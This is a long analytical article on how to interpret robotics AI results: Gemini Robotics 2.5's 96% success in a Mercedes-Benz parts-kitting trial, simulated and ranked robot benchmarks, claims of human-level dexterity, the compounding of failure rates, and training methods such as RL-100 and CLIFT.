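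The ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot had five-fingered SharpaWave hands, according to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, a Slovenian report on the trial. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate.

A bracket is in some ways easier to handle than a ribbon or a strawberry, because it keeps its shape and a firm grip won't damage it. But the shiny metal reflects the factory lights, and brackets in a pile can hook into each other, so that lifting one drags a second along.

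智东西 and 宋 paraphrase Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's co-founder and chief executive, as saying that the model improved markedly after just a few weeks of post-training (further training for this particular job). He also said, in their paraphrase, that it performed only slightly worse when the robot moved to the real production line.

The small drop is encouraging, because a robot can easily perform worse when the lighting, the containers or the height of a table changes. But neither report gives the success rate before the move. If it was 98%, the drop of two percentage points to 96% would mean that the robot failed twice as often on the line as it had before the move.

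The few weeks of post-training are also a drawback. Training the robot to handle hoses next may take a plant another few weeks, or perhaps less if much of the skill carries over.

Cardenas is not a neutral witness, since Apptronik makes the robot. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company also opened a site in Austin, Texas, to collect data for training humanoids with DeepMind. Mercedes-Benz, as a possible customer, has more reason to be critical, but none of the news reports on the trial quotes the company on how well the robot did.

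### What 96% could mean

DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the time the task took or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网. Monitor reports that Google also gave no figures for how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help them.

It's also unclear what DeepMind counted as a success. The 96% could be the share of brackets the robot placed correctly or the share of whole kits it completed without a mistake. The table shows how much this matters if mistakes are independent.

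| Brackets per kit | Kits without a mistake, if 96% counts brackets | Brackets placed correctly, if 96% counts kits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 82% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 66% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 44% | 99.8% |

With ten brackets per kit, a robot that places 96% of brackets correctly spoils about a third of its kits and would need someone beside it all day. A robot that completes 96% of its kits correctly makes only about one mistake in 245 brackets and might need only occasional checks.

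Retries complicate this further, since the robot may still place a bracket that slips on the first attempt. If 96% is the first-attempt success rate and the robot can retry each failure once with the same chance of success, it would place 99.8% of brackets correctly and complete 98% of ten-bracket kits.

The number of trials determines how precise the figure is. The 95% confidence interval for the robot's true success rate is about 80% to 99% if it succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and 94% to 97% if it succeeded in 480 of 500. DeepMind may also have combined the results from the two plants, in which case one could have reached 99% and the other 93%.

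The length of the trial matters because some problems take time to appear. The last few brackets in a container lie flat on the bottom or in the corners, where fingers have trouble getting under them. A short trial with full containers wouldn't reveal this problem. It also wouldn't test whether the robot can work a full shift. The previous Apollo ran for four hours on one battery, according to Monitor, and Apptronik hasn't published the battery life of Apollo 2.

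Human help could have raised the success rate considerably. If the robot placed 96 of 100 brackets correctly, but a technician had to untangle the pile for ten of those 96, its success rate without help would be 86%. Such help is harder to avoid in a factory than in a laboratory, because a stuck robot may hold up the line and the nearest worker will naturally step in.

The seriousness of a 4% failure rate depends partly on how fast the line runs. If a line produces one car a minute and each car needs one kit, there will be a bad kit about every 25 minutes. An empty slot is a minor nuisance because a worker can see it and fetch the missing bracket. A wrong bracket is worse because nobody may notice until it fails to fit. Abel considers 4% serious on a car line and points out that DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept, not a deployment.

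### One trained task and an average over 200

The factory trial described in Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) can't validate DeepMind's laboratory results, because it measured something else. DeepMind claims that success rates in the laboratory rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model. The factory figure of 96% is one model's success rate on one task, with no earlier model for comparison. Gasgoo's report, written for the car trade, nevertheless calls car manufacturing "a key proving ground for the model validation".

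The reported 96% on the brackets is equally consistent with a small or a large gain over the earlier model, had DeepMind given that model the same weeks of post-training. The new model's relative gain would be only 7% if the earlier one had then reached 90%, but 100% if it had reached 48%.

The closest earlier result is in the July charts, where Gemini Robotics 2 scored 78.9% on kitting with varied tools. But that test used a Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers and different objects, and DeepMind used one general model for all its July tasks. The difference between 78.9% and 96% could come from the new model, the post-training, the hands or the brackets.

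A robot's success rate on a single task is also a poor guide to its average, because success rates vary widely between tasks. In DeepMind's own charts, Gemini Robotics 2.5 always picked up the pastries but folded the trousers only 40% of the time. A robot could easily succeed 96% of the time on 20 of 200 tasks whether its average across all 200 was 50% or 80%.

The difference is even larger for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes tests in which it controlled a robot arm. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, so the block test alone would have overstated the model's overall success rate.

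The partners also chose the brackets deliberately. They presumably picked a job that they thought the robot could learn and that Mercedes-Benz needed done, then trained the robot for it. A low score wouldn't have refuted the laboratory figures either. If Apollo 2 had managed only 60%, the cause might have been the light in the plant or too little post-training, and the model could still have been much better than its predecessor on the 200 laboratory tasks.

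The trial does support the narrower claim that DeepMind and Apptronik can train this model to do one factory job fairly reliably within weeks. A car manufacturer may care more about that than about the average over 200 tasks. To connect the factory result with the laboratory claim, DeepMind would need to post-train the old and new models on the same data and alternate them at the same workstation.

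### Language models in control of a humanoid

Outside evaluators usually test models from several developers on the same tasks and publish a ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, started doing this for robots in October 2026 with a preview of AA-Robotics, a test in which language models control physical robot arms in the company's laboratory.

A month later Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, whose method it describes in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The test uses a virtual copy of the Unitree G1 humanoid, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The robot has to do ten household and light industrial tasks, including carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor.

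Each language model works as a coding agent, a program that can write and run code. It gets five practice attempts at a task, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes and code it writes. The evaluator then runs it in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Every scored attempt starts from a fresh copy of the notes, so the model can't learn from earlier scored attempts.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a success rule for each task. When the robot makes pour-over coffee, for instance, at least 150 millilitres of water must go through the dripper, and it may spill no more than 5%. A full success earns 100 points and an unfinished attempt earns partial credit. The results for the three best models are below. (The last column is a calculation from the other two.)

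| Model | Overall score | Successes in 100 attempts | Average credit for a failed attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 18 successes is too large to be explained by luck in individual attempts, which would typically shift the difference by about seven. Luck could easily explain the gap of two between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol.

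Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt without moving a package. But across 90 attempts at the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

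Readers can check much more here than in DeepMind's announcement, because they know the tasks, the rules for success and the number of attempts. But all ten scored attempts at a task depend on the same practice session, so one misleading note could spoil them all, and a second session might give a noticeably different score. The robot is simulated, so a high score may not carry over to a real one, as happened with the ACE-CaP Team's charger program.

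The test would also need changes before it could include Gemini Robotics 2.5. The test measures how well a model writes code and learns from its own notes, and a VLA does neither. DeepMind would have to adapt the model to the G1's body, and the evaluator would have to decide what counts as practice for a model that takes no notes.

### Playground's Robot Intelligence Index

A single benchmark can favour one kind of model, so Playground combines many of them into its Robot Intelligence Index. Each model gets a rating that depends on how often it outscores other models on the same benchmark. If one model is rated *d* points above another, its odds of outscoring that model are

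odds = 10^(*d* / 400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. This works like the Bradley–Terry ranking of robot models, but with strengths on a different scale.

Playground uses π0, the best robot-control model in the index in October 2024, as its reference point, with a rating of about 1,250. By 23 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 2,051, which means the odds of it outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1 in its favor. The leading model's odds of outscoring π0 had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

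Playground describes the acceleration in both odds and rating points. The leader's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year to August. Those increases are worth about 380 and 150 rating points, so the leader gained 2.5 times as many points in the three months as in the whole year.

The change was even sharper on precision tasks. Playground found no measurable progress on them from August 2025 to August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise within three months in the leading model's odds of outscoring a rival. A rise that large turns an even chance into about a 95% chance.

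The odds reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, so they don't mean the robots became 21 times as precise. If a rival reliably fits 10 pegs in 100 and the new model reliably fits 12, the new model wins every comparison but fails 88 times in 100. A buyer would also want to know the success rates on the precision tasks.

Playground has one result that is closer to an absolute measure, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% over a year and then to 43% in three months. Despite this gain, the best model still falls short of 80% on more than half of these tasks.

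According to Playground, most of the jump in those three months came from coding agents, while models built specifically for robots stayed on the slower two-year trend. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days. The rise on precision tasks is therefore probably also mostly due to language models, and it isn't evidence about Gemini Robotics 2.5, even though DeepMind released that model during the same period.

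Playground also has a commercial interest in these findings. Its website invites developers to have their models evaluated, and reports of rapid progress draw attention to its rankings. The figures may still be right, but results that readers can trace to the underlying benchmarks deserve more weight. Some ratings are also less certain than others. GPT-6.2 Sol's, for example, is based on only one robot benchmark.

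### Who can test Gemini Robotics 2.5

None of these evaluations has a published result for Gemini Robotics 2.5. The Google models that Playground discusses, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, are general-purpose.

Argon also took part in RoboColiseum, a simulated contest between four language models. It finished last overall but did well at sorting parcels, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four models lost to Paimon, a model built for controlling robots, at general manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. But in Playground's index, two language models outrank every dedicated robot model. Because rankings differ between evaluations, Argon's results are a poor guide to how Gemini Robotics 2.5 would do.

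The main obstacle to testing 2.5 is that only DeepMind's robotics partners have the model. Abel names Apptronik, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics among them. Artificial Analysis can test a new language model as soon as a developer sells access to it, but outsiders have been able to test only one Gemini Robotics model this way, the planner ER 2. Testing the planner with another company's VLA would measure how well it plans, but not how well 2.5 performs physical tasks such as tying a bow.

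The partners can run their own tests, but they have commercial reasons to publish good results and keep poor ones private. Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose ten partners each run 25 trials of a task on which the model's true success rate is 85%. The chance that at least one of them records 24 or more successes is about 62%, and that partner could truthfully announce a success rate of at least 96%. There is no evidence that this happened at Mercedes-Benz, but readers can't tell how many other trials took place.

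DeepMind could allow an outside test without releasing Gemini Robotics 2.5 by running the model on its own servers while an evaluator's robot sends camera images and receives movement commands. The network delay would slow the robot somewhat, so the test would measure success rates more reliably than speed. The evaluator would need a robot that the model already supports, such as the Franka Duo, or enough recordings to adapt the model to a different robot.

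The evaluator would also have to report the whole set-up, because the software around a model can change its score. In one RoboColiseum experiment, the complete system put a block in a box in all four layouts tested. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating a failed attempt to place it.

With that access, an outsider could choose tasks that DeepMind had never seen and run Gemini Robotics 2.5 and its predecessor in random order, as RoboArena does with other models.

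## Judging the distance to human-level precision

Gemini Robotics 2.5 could beat its predecessor at every task and still be far worse than a person. DeepMind's robotics director, Kanishka Rao, has been cautious about how far the model still is from human performance, but the company has not been cautious in its marketing.

Rao made his fullest remarks in July 2026, when DeepMind showed Gemini Robotics 2 to reporters. He called true dexterity a distant goal, according to *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. He said that robots move slowly because they must pause to think through decisions that people make intuitively, and that they learn far less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one or two mistakes.

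In the same week, Google advertised that its planner, ER 2, could direct a robot without "stop-and-think" pauses. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different pauses. ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which shortens the wait between steps. Within each step, the VLA still has to compute every movement.

In November, after the release of 2.5, Ars Technica reported that Rao had called the remaining gap a "steep road". He could have meant the 4% of failures in the Mercedes-Benz trial or the gap to human precision in general. The second gap is much larger because human precision covers everything people do with their hands, while more training on a few kinds of bracket might remove most of the 4%. Rao's July remarks were about dexterity in general, so the broader meaning seems more likely, but he may have had both in mind.

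### "Human-level dexterity" on the product page

In July, DeepMind promised "a new level of dexterity" on the product page for Gemini Robotics 2, for delicate actions "like screwing in a light bulb and tying knots". That model failed to screw in the bulb in almost two out of three attempts, so DeepMind was evidently willing to advertise an unreliable skill. This is relevant when judging the "human-level" claim on the 2.5 product page.

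The November claim fits Rao's caution best if it is about the hand. Engineers usually count between 20 and 30 degrees of freedom in a human hand, so a robot hand with 22 is about as mobile as a person's, and the new model can use it. But the claim can't mean that the robot does everyday jobs as well as a person. In DeepMind's November charts, Gemini Robotics 2.5 hung up a cardigan in 62% of attempts and folded trousers in 40%, while almost any adult would manage both nearly every time.

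### Putting a person at the controls

A proper human comparison needs the same task done in three ways: by a person by hand, by a person controlling the robot remotely, and by the model controlling the same robot. All three must use the same starting arrangements and the same success rule.

As an invented example, suppose people seal 99 of 100 ziplock bags by hand and 80 when controlling the robot remotely, while the model seals 40. The robot's body and remote controls account for the drop from 99 to 80, and the model accounts for the further drop to 40, since a person has shown that the same hardware can do better. If people had also sealed only 40 bags through the robot, a better model might not help much until someone improved the robot's hand.

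A remote operator's result is only a lower limit on what the hardware can do. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to push a T-shaped block into a target position. In the time the robot took to succeed 20 times, an expert operating the same robot succeeded 17 times and a beginner 13 times. The expert had also recorded the robot's training examples. Someone pushing the block by hand would probably have been faster than all three, but the team did not report that comparison.

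DeepMind used remote operators in its July test of the planner, ER 2. eesel AI copied the scores from DeepMind's chart:

| What carried out the instructions | With ER 1.6 as planner | With ER 2 as planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person controlling a robot remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A real VLA | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A simulated VLA | 37.4% | 42.9% |

If the tasks were the same in each row, replacing the VLA with a person added 14 points to ER 2's score. The remaining 26 points were lost even when a person controlled the movements, so they probably reflect bad plans or tasks that were hard to do through the robot. The 14 points may overstate how much the VLA's movements lowered the score, because a person can also make sense of a vague instruction, as eesel AI also points out.

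These scores measure how well the planner directs a job. To test dexterity, DeepMind would have to give the operator and the VLA the same simple instruction, such as "seal the bag", and leave the planner out.

### Accuracy, reliability, speed and learning

"Human-level" could mean how close the hand gets to its target, how rarely the robot fails, how fast it works or how quickly it learns. A robot can match people on one of these and be far behind on another.

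The main obstacle to accuracy is usually working out the right position from camera images and correcting it when the part touches something, rather than the motors. Many industrial arms can return to a programmed position to within about a tenth of a millimetre, which is better than a person can do freehand. An evaluator could have the robot and a person put pegs into increasingly tight holes, and record the tightest fit each manages in 95% of attempts.

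A robot's success rate at insertion depends on how tight the fit is as well as how accurate the robot is. Suppose its sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millimetre. If the hole allows an error of one millimetre to either side, the peg goes in 68% of the time. The same robot succeeds 95% of the time if the hole allows two millimetres, and 99.7% if it allows three. We therefore can't convert Gemini Robotics 2's 89.6% success rate on precise insertion into an error in millimetres without knowing how tight the fit was.

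To compare reliability, the evaluator counts how often the robot and a human worker fail at the same job. This takes many trials because people rarely fail at routine work. If a worker spoils one tray of parts in 1,000, the robot would have to fill about 3,000 trays without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as reliable. A factory could collect this data during normal production. The 96% from the Mercedes-Benz trial would be much more informative alongside the error rate of the people who usually fill those trays.

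Comparing a robot's speed with a person's requires times for successful attempts and a choice between a person operating the robot remotely and one using their own hands. The remote operator is much easier to beat. DeepMind's reported speed gain of 20% to 30% compares two models, so it doesn't show how far either one is from human speed. A robot that takes four times as long as a person would need more than five successive speed gains of 30% to catch up.

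Learning is the hardest of the four to compare fairly. An adult who has never used a pipette has spent decades handling objects, and a VLA has learned from a large collection of recordings. The evaluator should give both the same demonstration of a task that is new to them, such as opening an unusual latch, and count the attempts each needs before succeeding five times in a row.

Rao's remark about one or two mistakes describes this kind of test, in which a VLA is at a disadvantage because a failed attempt ordinarily doesn't change the model. The robot may see that the latch is still closed and try again, but it will start the next trial with the same model unless developers have trained it further. Even adapting On-Device 2 to a new robot takes about 200 examples, according to Parada, roughly a hundred times as many as the one or two mistakes in Rao's comparison.

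DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a comparison between Gemini Robotics 2.5 and people on any of these four measures, and the product page that makes the "human-level" claim doesn't include one.

### How small failure rates add up

Small failure rates add up over the steps of any long job, as they do over the brackets in a kit. If the steps are independent and the robot can't correct a mistake, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

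| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 7% | less than 0.01% |
| 96% | 66% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 96% to 99% more than doubles a robot's chance of finishing a 25-step job. Clearing a table can easily take 25 steps, and at 96% per step the robot would finish only about one time in three, which a household would hardly accept.

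The steps are rarely independent in practice, so the real figure can be lower or higher than the one in the table. It is lower if a crookedly placed plate makes the next one harder to stack. It is higher if all the failures happen in the 4% of jobs where sunlight blinds the camera, because the robot then finishes the other 96% without a mistake, however many steps they have.

Recovery from mistakes changes the result even more. Let *p* be the success rate per step and *c* the chance that, after a failure, the robot notices it and the scene still allows another try. With one retry, the success rate per step becomes

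*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

At *p* = 96%, a robot that can retry every failure finishes 96% of 25-step jobs, compared with 36% without retries. If it can retry only half of its failures, it finishes 59%.

The robot can't try again after dropping a glass, but it can after many other failures if it detects them. In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 correctly judged success or failure from video 82.4% of the time, according to eesel AI. If it detected 82.4% of failures and the robot could retry after all of those, the robot would finish about 81% of the 25-step jobs. ER 2 may detect a larger or smaller share of failures, because the 82.4% also includes its judgements of successful attempts. It will also sometimes mistake a success for a failure, and the robot may then undo finished work, such as a tied bow, by trying again.

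Some models don't react to their failures. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 on a humanoid that had to put a bottle into a cup carrier. When the bottle slipped and tipped over, the robot often went through the insertion motion with an empty hand. Gemini Robotics On-Device detected failed grasps more often and tried again.

### A thousand successes in a row

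Robots can already be extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Lei and colleagues trained robots on eight such tasks, including folding a towel, pouring nuts, unscrewing a nut and folding a cardboard box. In the final tests, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 trials.

Training had three stages. The robot first imitated recordings of people controlling it. It then practised, and the team retrained it on its own attempts, with a reward for success and a small penalty for taking longer. In the last stage, the robot kept learning directly from live attempts to get rid of the remaining rare failures.

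The better of two imitation-only methods averaged 67.8% across the eight tasks. The average was 91.8% after the second stage, which took about 45 hours of practice, and 100% after the third, which took about 40. The last eight percentage points therefore took nearly as much robot time as the 24 before them.

With no failures in 1,000 trials, the average failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the mix of trials the team ran. Towel folding made up 300 of them, while one of the two orange-juicing tasks had only 50, and 50 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The total also combines two versions of the controller. The team didn't run the faster version on that juicing task, for safety reasons, because it handled a slippery contact badly, so the total excludes the combination most likely to fail.

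There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. The juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. If each glass took three minutes (a pace assumed here for illustration), that would be 140 glasses, which would suggest a failure rate below about 2%. In a bowling contest, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts and human players succeeded in 14 of 25, so it was clearly more reliable than those players at this task.

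The robots were less reliable when something changed. The block-pushing robot's success rate fell from 100% to 80% when the team put unfamiliar objects on the table, and the towel-folding robot's fell to 80% on towels of a new shape. The average across six such changes was 90%. A household robot would encounter a new container almost every day, but pouring into one worked only 60% of the time, even after one to three hours of further training.

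Each task also had its own controller, so the 1,000 successes don't show that a single model could do all eight jobs this well. Lei and colleagues suggest applying their method to larger models that handle many tasks, but they haven't tested this. The eight tasks took about 97 hours of demonstrations and robot time. At that rate, 200 tasks would take one robot about 100 days, running day and night.

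### Training a Gemini model on its failures

CLIFT is closer to DeepMind's own models. Chen and colleagues, from UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, used it to train Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They could send new examples to DeepMind's training service but couldn't see or change the model's internals.

The team began with two hours of remotely controlled demonstrations for each task. The robot then made 100 attempts, and a separate AI model scored how well each moment went. The team had calibrated that model with 100 human judgements about which of two attempts was better. They cut the attempts into short stretches of movement and compared each stretch with others that had started from a similar-looking situation. They labelled the top 30% "positive" and the rest "negative". They then trained the robot's own model on all the stretches and, during later attempts,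 asked it for "positive" movements.

This lets the model learn from failed attempts as well. If the robot picks up a plate neatly and then drops it while passing it to the other hand, the grasp can still count as a good example. After two rounds of practice and retraining, the success rates had risen on all three tasks:

| Task | After demonstrations only | After two rounds | Starting layouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
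| Pack an object in a box | 93% | 100% | 6 |
| Put a bottle into a cup carrier | 70% | 98% | 10 |
| Pass a plate from hand to hand and set it down | 53% | 96% | 5 |

When the team instead kept only the best 30% of whole attempts, the plate task reached about 84%. Most of the discarded attempts were failures, so learning from failures seems to have raised the result by around 12 percentage points. The robot also learned to approach the cup carrier again after a failed insertion, although nobody had demonstrated this.

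Still, the robot made far more than one or two mistakes before it adjusted. On the plate task, it failed 47 of its first 100 attempts, before the first retraining. The team then had to retrain the original model from the beginning, because the service doesn't let users continue from an earlier version.

The tests also reused the layouts from practice. With five layouts and 100 attempts per round, the robot faced each plate arrangement about 20 times. Its four failures in the last round could all have come from one layout, which would put its success rate there at only about 80%. Keeping the layouts fixed made the comparisons between models fair, but the 96% covers only five practiced arrangements, and the robot might do much worse if someone put the plate somewhere new.
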